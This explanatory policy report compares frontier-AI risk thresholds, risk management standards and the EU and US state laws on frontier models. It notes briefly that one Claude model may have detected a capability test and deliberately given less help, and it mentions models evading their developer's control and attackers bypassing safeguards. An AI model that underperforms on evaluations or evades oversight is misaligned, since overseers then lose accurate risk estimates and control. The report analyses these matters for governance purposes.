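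A model of one kind of disaster would better match a legal limit on single incidents. GovAI published two such studies in July 2026. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates the damage from self-spreading programs like WannaCry and NotPetya, using historical cases and a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters. According to *Threat Modeling*, an attack on the American power grid of the size it considers would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded attack on a grid. Both questions are narrow enough for people to argue about the evidence, but a regulator would need many such studies to cover a whole area of risk.

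### Biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues found that they couldn't set a threshold for biology, although it looks like the easiest area to agree on because the companies word their lower thresholds so similarly. Nobody has the measurements to go with that wording.

Cybercrime happens constantly, so researchers can count attempts, successes and losses and correct a bad estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody has observed a realistic number of attempts, a success rate or a typical amount of harm. Experts have to estimate all three parts of the formula by imagining events that haven't occurred. More careful interviews can make their estimates more consistent, but there are no outcomes to test them against.

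Murray and colleagues are slightly more hopeful, since the lack of recent attacks at least sets an upper limit on the yearly chance of one. But if there had been no attack of a certain kind in 20 years, that chance could still be as high as about 14% at the usual 95% confidence, which rules out very little for an event that might kill millions of people. The limit also doesn't show how much a new model would change the chance.

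The other gap is the lack of a test comparable to the cyber range. No unsaturated, independently validated test covers the whole process from idea to harm. Written tests mostly measure knowledge, but the remaining obstacles are largely practical.

Anthropic's trials, in which experts try to produce a full plan with and without a model, come closer. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the factor of two that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so the whole pattern could be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have detected the test and given less help than it could. Only Anthropic runs these trials, so nobody else can repeat them.

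The wording of the thresholds is not fully settled. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its lower threshold. It also wrote that "many models already" gave significant help on a literal reading of the upper threshold, although it didn't think this matched the risk it was worried about.

Anterola and colleagues therefore describe what a threshold would look like if the evidence existed. Experts would estimate how much a model improves the chance of success at each step, and a simulation would combine their estimates. A model would cross the threshold if it raised the overall chance of success by more than a set factor, such as two, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results. The improvement would also have to come from the steps that currently stop people, rather than steps where AI already helps a lot.

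The last condition makes sense. When every step has to succeed, doubling one step's chance of success doubles the chance that the whole attempt succeeds. But a step that already works 90% of the time can't become twice as likely to work, so a large improvement has to come from steps that usually fail.

The choice of the 90th percentile is more surprising. It appears to mean that the threshold would trigger whenever there was at least a one-in-ten chance that the model had doubled an attacker's chance of success. The less certain the experts were, the more easily it would trigger. The cyber rule uses the lower end of an interval, so uncertainty makes it harder to trigger. Because the two thresholds treat uncertainty in opposite ways, they aren't really on one scale. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though caution under uncertainty is easier to justify for pandemics than for ransomware.

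A factor of two also doesn't measure harm. Doubling a one-in-a-billion chance matters much less than doubling a one-in-a-hundred chance, and the paper gives no values for the number of attempts or the harm of a success. The missing estimates may come from a group led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, which is developing ways to assess these weapons risks for the EU's AI Act. SaferAI is doing the group's risk modelling.

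### AI research: twice the pace or five times

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues compare how fast AI is improving with how fast it used to improve, instead of using expected harm. Nobody has seen fully automated research, and it would cause harm mostly by making other dangers arrive sooner.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds seem far apart. Anthropic's involves progress at double the normal rate, which it explains as two years of progress in one. OpenAI's Critical level involves progress at five times the 2024 rate, kept up "for several months". The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'Intelligence Artificielle (CeSIA), where one of the paper's authors works, campaigns for shared limits on AI. It cites this gap on its Manifund funding page as an example of diverging thresholds.

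The paper shows that the gap is smaller than it looks, because the two companies have different lengths of time in mind. Call the normal rate of progress r₀ per year. At double the rate for a year, the progress beyond what would have happened anyway is

$$(2r_0 - r_0) \times 1 = r_0$$

At five times the rate for m months, it is

$$(5r_0 - r_0) \times \frac{m}{12} = \frac{m}{3}\,r_0$$

These are equal when m is 3. A company that makes 24 months' progress in 12 months is a year ahead of schedule, and so is one that makes 15 months' progress in 3 months. The result is the same if capability grows exponentially, as long as the rates are growth rates.

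The comparison depends on "several months" meaning three. If it means six, OpenAI's threshold takes twice as much added progress as Anthropic's. The comparison also depends on both companies having the same normal rate in mind, although their baselines differ. Anthropic's latest policy also sets the threshold at double the fastest rate the company has seen without much help from AI, which could make it harder to reach than the paper assumed.

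Anterola and colleagues propose OpenAI's version of the threshold as the common minimum. It is met when progress is at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They picked it because it takes a more capable model to reach, which makes it less demanding for companies. Any company that accepts an earlier trigger should have no objection to a later one. OpenAI's version is also compatible with Google DeepMind's threshold, but only because Google DeepMind doesn't say how much acceleration is "substantial".

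This makes agreement easy but not very useful, because Anthropic and OpenAI would be agreeing to something they had more or less accepted already. The two triggers also aren't interchangeable, even though they represent the same amount of added progress. If AI progress ran at four times the normal rate for a year, that would be four years of progress, twice what Anthropic's threshold describes, but the common minimum wouldn't trigger because the rate never reached five times normal.

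A threshold based on how far ahead of schedule a company is would avoid this. A threshold of 12 months ahead would fit both companies' examples exactly, and the fourfold case would reach it after four months. It would also need a time limit, because a company that was only 10% faster than normal would reach 12 months ahead after ten years.

#### Did Mythos Preview cross the line?

To measure progress, the paper uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

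$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha(C - D)\big)$$

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steep it is. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They acknowledge that a single number can't really capture a model's abilities. Claude models, for example, did better at coding than their overall score predicted. Google DeepMind funded the work and is one of the companies whose progress would be measured against the threshold.

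According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch sets the scale of its index by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic publishes its own version of the index, based on different benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

On Anthropic's version, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, a gain of 16 points in 134 days. Anterola and colleagues based the normal rate on the gain from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also 16 points but took 357 days. Because the gains are equal, the ratio of the two rates is 357 / 134, or 2.66. Anthropic's models were improving more than twice as fast as before but much less than five times as fast, so Mythos Preview didn't cross the proposed line.

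The table compares it with the two companies' triggers and with the invented fourfold case.

| Case | Pace compared with normal | Length of time | Months ahead of schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trigger | 2 times | 12 months | 12 |
| OpenAI's trigger, if "several" means three | 5 times | 3 months | 12 |
| Mythos Preview | 2.66 times | 4.4 months | 7.3 |
| Invented fourfold case | 4 times | 12 months | 36 |

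The paper took the scores from a chart, so they could be slightly off. If each gain were wrong by a point in either direction, the ratio would still be between about 2.4 and 3.0. The baseline is a bigger worry. The proposal calls for a trend line fitted over a fixed period, but the example draws a line between two models, the second released in 2025. Even with a proper trend line, Ho and colleagues could estimate the yearly rate of improvement only to within about 20%. An error of that size in this baseline would put the ratio anywhere from about 2.2 to 3.3, still above two and below five.

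A ratio above two doesn't mean Mythos Preview crossed Anthropic's threshold, because the faster pace had lasted only four and a half months. That pace had put Anthropic about seven months ahead of schedule, while a full year at double speed would have put it 12 months ahead. Anthropic can also count a doubling it expects but hasn't yet seen, so it might reach its threshold sooner if it thought the pace would last.

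The three-month minimum exists because short intervals give erratic results. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were only 61 days apart, and the ratio over that period was 3.29. A company that happened to release two models a few weeks apart could appear to have sped up enormously.

But measuring by release dates also lets a company avoid the threshold by delaying a release. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview 134 days later, the same gain would have given a ratio of 1.33, even though its researchers could have used the model the whole time. A company that paused its releases out of caution would also seem to be slowing down, even if its research was speeding up. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model became available inside the company, but companies don't always publish that date, so auditors would need access to internal records.

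The measure also lags. If AI contributed to Mythos Preview's improvement over Opus 4.5, the help came from earlier models, since Mythos Preview didn't exist yet. By the time the index shows a speed-up, the company already has a better model it can use to speed up further.

None of this shows why progress got faster. A company might have bought more computing power or hired more people, so Anthropic's threshold requires that automation plausibly caused much of the change. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether models are also improving quickly on tests of AI research and whether the company is using much more computation than before. Their own rule does not consider the cause. They argue that faster progress gives society less time to prepare for weapons and cyberattacks, whatever causes it.

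That seems right for a trigger, because a company that had to prove the cause before acting could argue about it for months, and would be the only one with the data. The cause matters more for deciding what to do next. A speed-up from a single large purchase of chips will probably fade unless the company keeps buying more, while one that comes from AI doing the research could lead to further speed-ups.

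## What do risk management standards ask for that safety frameworks leave out?

Under risk management standards, a company should justify its limits on risk, search for dangers nobody has listed yet, use test results to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and decide whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable. The developers' safety frameworks cover most of this in little detail. They also contain some things the general standards lack, mainly named dangers, triggers for further testing and a role for outside testers.

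### The process in ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote ISO 31000 as guidance for any organisation that manages risk. ISO/IEC 23894, which ISO published with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), applies ISO 31000's risk management process to AI. Because both are guidance, a company can follow them but can't earn a certificate for doing so.

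If the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, followed this process, it would take five steps:

1. Set criteria. Before testing anything, the company decides how to measure likelihood and consequences, and how much risk it will accept.
2. Identify risks. Its staff look for every foreseeable way in which Heron could cause harm, and note what they don't know.
3. Analyse them. They estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, taking into account the existing safeguards and how well those work.
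4. Evaluate them. They compare the estimates with the criteria.
5. Treat them. If a risk is too high, they remove its source, make the harm less likely or limit the damage. Then they estimate the "residual risk", meaning whatever remains, and do more if it is still too high.

AI companies usually use "evaluation" to mean a test of a model. The standards treat such testing as part of step 3 and use "risk evaluation" to mean the comparison in step 4.

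### Five frameworks beside the standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares this process with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative led the work. Three of the authors belong to SaferAI, which also graded the frameworks, so the two studies aren't fully independent. The comparison uses 2025 versions of the frameworks, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised theirs.

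| Step | What the standards call for | What the five frameworks mostly contain |
|---|---|---|
| Set criteria | A justified measure of acceptable risk, linked to likelihood and consequences | Thresholds for capabilities or outcomes, described in words |
| Identify | An open-ended search | A list of severe dangers, chosen in advance |
| Analyse | Several techniques, leading to an estimate of risk | Tests of the model, with some threat modelling |
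| Evaluate | A recorded comparison of risk with the criteria | A comparison of capability with a threshold |
| Treat | A justified plan for safeguards and a judgement on residual risk | A range of possible safeguards, with few details of how the company will apply them |

The companies rarely explain why they set their thresholds where they did. Ziosi and colleagues describe Anthropic as one of the most explicit, because it wrote that it had loosely modelled its "AI Safety Levels" on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. This explains where the format came from, but not why the right point to act is when a model can help a science graduate make a known weapon, rather than when it can help a specialist a little. It is also unclear whether levels with the same name, such as OpenAI's High levels for biology and for cyberattacks, represent the same amount of risk.

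The search for risks is also narrower in the frameworks. OpenAI and Meta each limited it to risks with roughly the four features that the Frontier Model Forum lists, and OpenAI also required a risk to be measurable. That requirement can exclude a large danger that nobody knows how to test for yet. OpenAI could reasonably answer that a threshold is useless if nobody can measure whether a model has reached it. A company following ISO 31000 would still record the danger and the uncertainty about it, even if it couldn't set a threshold. The frameworks seldom discuss the limits of what the company knows.

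Engineers in other industries have methods for this kind of search. With a fault tree, they start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. In a hazard and operability study, a team asks what would happen if each part of a design did too much, too little or the opposite of its job. According to Ziosi and colleagues, researchers have done little to explore how such methods apply to frontier AI. The companies mention red-teaming and threat modelling, but seldom explain how they use either to find new risks.

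The most consequential gap is in the third step. The five companies rely mainly on model tests, and their frameworks often don't make clear how staff turn a result into an estimate of real-world risk, or how they combine conflicting results. The calculations of expected harm in the previous section are one attempt to fill this gap, but they rely heavily on guesswork.

Some of the standards' demands are easier to meet. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, lets a manufacturer reuse the analysis of a similar device, but only after systematically checking how the differences between the devices could create hazards. AI developers do something similar. Meta chose tests by looking at comparable models, and Anthropic decided whether a new model needed a full assessment by checking whether it was notably more capable than its predecessors. Ziosi and colleagues couldn't tell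 whether either company checked the differences. If a new version of Heron had the same benchmark scores but could also operate laboratory equipment, the old analysis would no longer be enough.

ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, also ranks the ways to reduce risk. A manufacturer should first make the design safe, then add guards, and only then rely on warnings to users. For Heron, this might mean first removing dangerous biology from the training data, then adding a filter, and only then relying on terms of use. Guide 51 also calls for assessing the risk before and after these measures, which Microsoft made part of its framework.

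The companies have moved closer to the standards on residual risk. In 2025, Meta already assessed residual risk before deciding whether to release a model, and Microsoft considered whether a model's benefits outweighed that risk. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since added similar assessments, but neither has said how much residual risk it would accept.

Ziosi and colleagues repeatedly point out that companies may do this work internally without publishing it, so some of the gaps may exist only in the published frameworks. But that is a weak defence for leaving out the reasons for thresholds. A company can explain why it chose a threshold in a few pages and without new science, whereas estimating the likelihood of a pandemic is very hard.

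### What the general standards lack

A company could follow ISO 31000 conscientiously and never think about biological weapons, because the standard gives a method for finding risks but doesn't list any. What the company finds therefore depends heavily on the imagination and honesty of the people looking. Safety frameworks at least guarantee that a developer will look at a few of the worst possibilities.

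Safety frameworks also specify what triggers a deeper assessment, such as Microsoft's early indicators of a dangerous capability. Ziosi and colleagues rarely found such triggers in general standards. They rarely found external testing either, which OpenAI's framework includes. Some frameworks also address the reporting of serious incidents, which ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 don't explicitly cover.

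A deeper difficulty is that the standards begin with a product's purpose and the setting where people will use it. A manufacturer of infusion pumps knows that nurses will use them on patients, but Heron's developer doesn't know whether its next customer will be a law firm, a laboratory or a teenager, so it can't tailor its criteria in the same way. It would learn something about how customers use Heron from its contracts with them and from monitoring after release. It can more easily define its own use of Heron for research, which is where the risks from automated AI research arise.

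The standards also change slowly. ISO reviews each standard every five years, whereas Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026. A standard that listed the best tests for dangerous capabilities in 2021 would have been useless by 2026. Slow revision does have an advantage, because a company can't quietly rewrite an international standard the month before it releases a model.

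### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation has the clearest example of a quantitative criterion. Catastrophic failures, meaning those that "would prevent continued safe flight and landing", must occur less than once in every billion flight hours. For a single aircraft flying continuously, that is less than one failure in about 114,000 years. The criterion specifies an outcome, a unit of exposure and a rate, so two engineers with the same evidence should agree on whether an aircraft meets it.

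Engineers estimate such a low rate by measuring how often individual parts fail and calculating how often the failures would coincide. If either of two independent systems can keep the aircraft flying, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers can't establish the rate just by observing flights, because they would need about 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure to be 95% confident of meeting the limit.

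AI developers have no such limit, partly because they lack accident data and partly because it isn't obvious what should take the place of a flight hour. A limit of one catastrophe per billion prompts would allow one every day if people sent Heron a billion prompts a day. A yearly limit avoids this problem, but it doesn't account for how widely people use the model, so the developer would have to forecast that.

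The calculation that assumes independent failures is also wrong when somebody is trying to cause the failures. Suppose Heron has three safeguards and each stops 999 out of 1,000 dangerous requests. If they failed independently, one request in a billion would get past all three. But an attacker can look for wording that defeats several safeguards at once, and can keep trying. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time. This shows that current safeguards are far less dependable than aircraft parts, although the figure isn't comparable with aviation's because most of these attacks wouldn't lead to anything like a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues add that systematic data on how well safeguards work in real use is hard to collect.

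Another, less technical reason is probably that a company would get terrible headlines if it announced that it would accept a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of contributing to a massacre, even if its competitors accepted a higher risk without saying so. Aviation regulators set the limit for the whole industry, so no airline has to announce its own.

ISO 31000 allows a company to express its risk criteria in words rather than as a numerical limit, if it explains them and applies them consistently. The developers' qualitative thresholds are therefore compatible with the standard in principle, but their weak point is that the developers don't justify them.

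### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the AI standard that companies can be certified against. It is a management-system standard, so it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes. Ziosi and colleagues left it out of their detailed comparison because risk management is only one part of it.

To get the certificate, a company hires an outside certification body to audit it. The auditors check whether it has an AI policy, people responsible for carrying it out, a procedure for assessing risks, records, internal audits and a way to correct mistakes. The certificate means the auditors found that the company's management system met the standard's requirements in the parts of the business the company chose to include.

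The certificate doesn't cover how a particular model behaves. The auditors don't measure how much Heron helps a novice make a pathogen, and the standard sets no capability level at which the company must stop. Heron's developer could assess the risk, accept it, file the paperwork correctly and keep its certificate.

Still, a company can't get the certificate without internal audits, which most of the frameworks leave out. A good management system makes it more likely that somebody will notice a problem and have the authority to act on it.

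The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published a similar document, the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and has four functions, which correspond roughly to ISO's steps. "Govern" covers responsibilities and culture, "map" covers the context and the search for risks, "measure" covers analysis, and "manage" covers decisions and safeguards. NIST doesn't certify companies against the framework or set an acceptable level of risk.

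NIST added a profile for generative AI in 2024. It names particular risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, so it is more specific than ISO 31000, but it has no threshold that would stop a release. A developer could use the profile to organise its work but would still need a safety framework to decide what to do about Heron.

### How a European standard gets legal effect

Under *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a high-risk AI system or general-purpose model that conforms to a harmonised European standard "shall be presumed" to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as software for screening job applicants. A company that follows ISO 31000 or NIST's framework gets no special treatment under the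 Act.

Suppose a company sells a screening tool and follows the harmonised standard on quality management. If a regulator thinks the company's quality management is inadequate, the regulator has to prove it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities. The company can comply in some other way, but then it has to show that it complies. This presumption of compliance covers only what the standard covers, so following the quality management standard creates no presumption that the tool is accurate.

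The Commission requests a standard, and CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies for general and electrotechnical matters, draft it through a joint committee called JTC 21. National standards bodies then comment on the draft and normally vote on it. After the standard is published, the Commission checks it against the law, and the presumption applies only if the Commission then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

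The Commission decided against using ISO/IEC 42001 for the quality management system that the AI Act requires because the standard's goals and definitions don't match the Act's. The definitions of risk illustrate the problem. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are the organisation's own. A company could therefore treat discrimination against applicants mainly as a risk of being sued and manage it by buying insurance, which would protect the company but not the applicants.

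In 2024, JTC 21 declined to develop two of the key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2024). The committee's draft risk management standard, *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), defines risk by the probability and severity of harm and covers health, safety and fundamental rights. It states that it isn't for managing risks faced by organisations.

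### One finished standard

By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the AI Act was in place. The table shows the status of that standard and some of the others. The prefix "pr" marks a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In development; draft issued for comment in May |
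| prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development |
| None | General-purpose models | Not yet requested |

The quality management standard EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft) supports Article 17 of the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), which announced its publication in July, claims that it "changes everything". That seems exaggerated, since it covers only one of the ten areas in which the Commission had asked for standards. It gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published a Commission decision citing it, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation.

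Work on the standards is well behind schedule. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, records that the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional shortcut that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it gets a positive response from the national bodies (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Any comments then have to wait for the next version, so the first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* lists a formal vote on EN 18286 that closed in June 2026, so that standard doesn't seem to have used the shortcut.

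EU legislators cited the missing standards when they postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the EU already regulates.

The risk management draft is the closest European counterpart to ISO 31000, and much of it addresses the criticisms that Ziosi and colleagues made of the companies' frameworks. Providers would have to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and judge the risk that remains after applying controls, including the overall risk remaining for the system. The draft also covers foreseeable misuse, including intentional misuse.

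The standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so two companies selling similar tools could set different limits and both conform, provided each could justify its choice. A justified limit is better than an unexplained threshold because a regulator would have reasons to examine, but the provider still makes the most important choice.

### General-purpose models

None of this gives Heron's developer a presumption of conformity for its duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. Article 40 allows for harmonised standards on such models, but the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. According to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, the Commission chose to test the Code of Practice first. The Commission presents the Code as a comparable tool, but following it doesn't give a developer the presumption.

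There is a good argument for waiting to put capability thresholds into a standard. Anthropic found its threshold for automated research hard to apply within months of writing it, and a European standard with the same wording would have taken far longer to correct. The drawback is that developers of the most dangerous models keep choosing their own criteria, even though companies that sell hiring software will eventually have a detailed standard to follow.

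A standard could avoid some of this problem by specifying the parts that change slowly. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a future standard for frontier AI require reasons for each threshold, an explicit link to likelihood and severity, and levels that represent comparable risks across different dangers. It would also state in advance which results could lead a company to strengthen its safeguards, withhold a model or stop developing it. Experts could then keep the list of tests in a separate document and update it every few months.

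## How far do the laws on frontier AI agree?

The main laws on frontier AI place mostly the same duties on developers, who must write a safety framework, assess their models for severe risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The laws differ in which models and harms they cover, and in who decides whether a model is safe enough. California, New York and Illinois mostly hold a developer to its own framework, while the EU's AI Act also lets a regulator decide that the developer did too little.

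The broadest comparison is *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. It covers nine texts up to June 2026: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. It is a good guide to the overall pattern but gets some details wrong. For example, it gives January 2027 as the start date for California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), but the law took effect on 1 January 2026, as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) states.

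The table follows the legal texts.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the regulator | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue needed for full duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
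| Usual deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Tests of the model, with exceptions | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit of the company |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

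### Shared duties

The three state laws are nearly identical. Under each, a large developer must publish a framework covering the same ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from using its models internally. It must review the framework every year. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and it can include these summaries in a system card. It must also regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

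New York's wording is slightly stronger than California's. California's law requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, according to an unofficial copy, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one.

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate their risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the Code sets out the steps. Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in July 2025, must still comply with the Act in some other way.

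CSIS lists publishing the framework as an element that all nine texts share, but the EU's requirement is weaker. A company that signs the Code gives its full framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The company has to publish only a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. In California, a company must publish the framework itself, though it can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details.

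The laws differ more on whistleblower protection. California and Illinois protect staff who work on these risks and report a serious danger, but New York's legislators removed similar provisions from their bill.

### Compute and revenue thresholds

The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the American one, and it has no revenue test. All the laws count the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as for the original training run. The table shows how the laws would apply to four hypothetical developers.

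| Developer | Training compute | Revenue last year | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron's developer | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $2 billion | Full duties | Full duties |
| A start-up with rich investors | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $50 million | Full duties | Basic model report and incident reports |
| A company somewhat behind the frontier | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $2 billion | Full duties | None |
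| A maker of small, efficient models | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $2 billion | Documentation and copyright duties, unless designated | None |

CSIS treats SB 53 as covering only companies with revenue above $500 million, but the law also requires any developer that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a short report on the model and report critical incidents (second row). These duties are weak in practice for smaller developers, because the penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large developers.

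Under the revenue test, the start-up wouldn't need a safety framework until the year after its revenue passed $500 million, even if it had billions of dollars from investors and the most capable model in the world. The Californian legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford the paperwork, but it is a poor measure of how close the company is to the frontier.

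It isn't clear how many models the American threshold covers. According to CSIS, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, was tracking three models above 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. CSIS concludes from this that SB 53 would cover only xAI and OpenAI. That is probably too few, because developers rarely publish their training compute and outsiders can't estimate it for every model. A company also becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

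New York's law doesn't cover companies that only use or build on someone else's model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A hospital that uses Heron in its appointment system therefore doesn't need a framework.

Any fixed compute threshold will also become less suitable as algorithms improve. In Anthropic's example of normal progress, algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁵ in just over two years. If Heron were dangerous today, another company could build an equally dangerous model in 2029 without crossing the American threshold. Society might have better defences by then, but the threshold doesn't depend on them.

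The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no such risk. An early version of SB 53 had a much slower equivalent, under which the attorney general would have had to ask the legislature to extend the law to smaller developers. The final law dropped that provision. Instead, California's Department of Technology recommends updated definitions every year, but the legislature has to adopt them.

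In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill than California's SB 53, objecting that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it targeted. SB 53 still has this problem, since it uses the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test.

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's original bill applied to models above 10²⁶ FLOP that had cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered cheaper models that learn from the outputs of larger ones, a technique called distillation. CSIS thinks legislators added this because of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million. New York dropped the distillation rule, which would have missed small, powerful models made in other ways. A Michigan bill would use cost alone, covering models that cost over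 $5 million from developers that spent over $100 million on such models in a year.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The state laws define catastrophic risk in almost identical words. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Serious injuries count toward the casualty threshold, although CSIS describes it as more than 50 deaths.

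The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

The condition about oversight excludes attacks in which a human is in charge. If Heron carried out an attack that did $2 billion of damage to a power company, the attack would fit the second category if Heron acted on its own, but not if a criminal directed it step by step. OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks has no such condition. A developer that tested only for the risks in the state laws could therefore miss the kind of cybercrime that seems most likely in the near term, in which people use a model as a tool.

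The laws also set a baseline for marginal risk by excluding information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Heron's developer can argue that the exclusion applies because a textbook already explains a certain step, but not because a rival's chatbot does. This baseline is stricter than Meta's and Microsoft's, and it leaves less room for risk creep.

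The EU's list of harms is longer and includes risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, such as large-scale manipulation. If Heron were very good at persuading people to stop voting, its developer would have to consider that risk under EU law, but not under any of the three state laws. The EU definition also has no fixed number of casualties. This lets it cover harms that are hard to count, but makes it less clear when a harm is big enough to qualify.

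### Reporting an incident

Under the Code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. California allows 15 days for any critical safety incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe one has happened. The Illinois limit comes from the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), although CSIS gives it as 15 days. All three states cut the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

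The laws also differ on what developers must report, which matters at least as much as the deadline. Suppose someone steals Heron's weights and nobody has been hurt yet. Under the Code, this would normally count as a serious cybersecurity breach, and the developer would have five days to report it. Under the state laws, theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the developer might not have to report it until someone had been hurt or killed. That is a strange gap in laws about catastrophic risk, because a warning would be most useful at the time of the theft.

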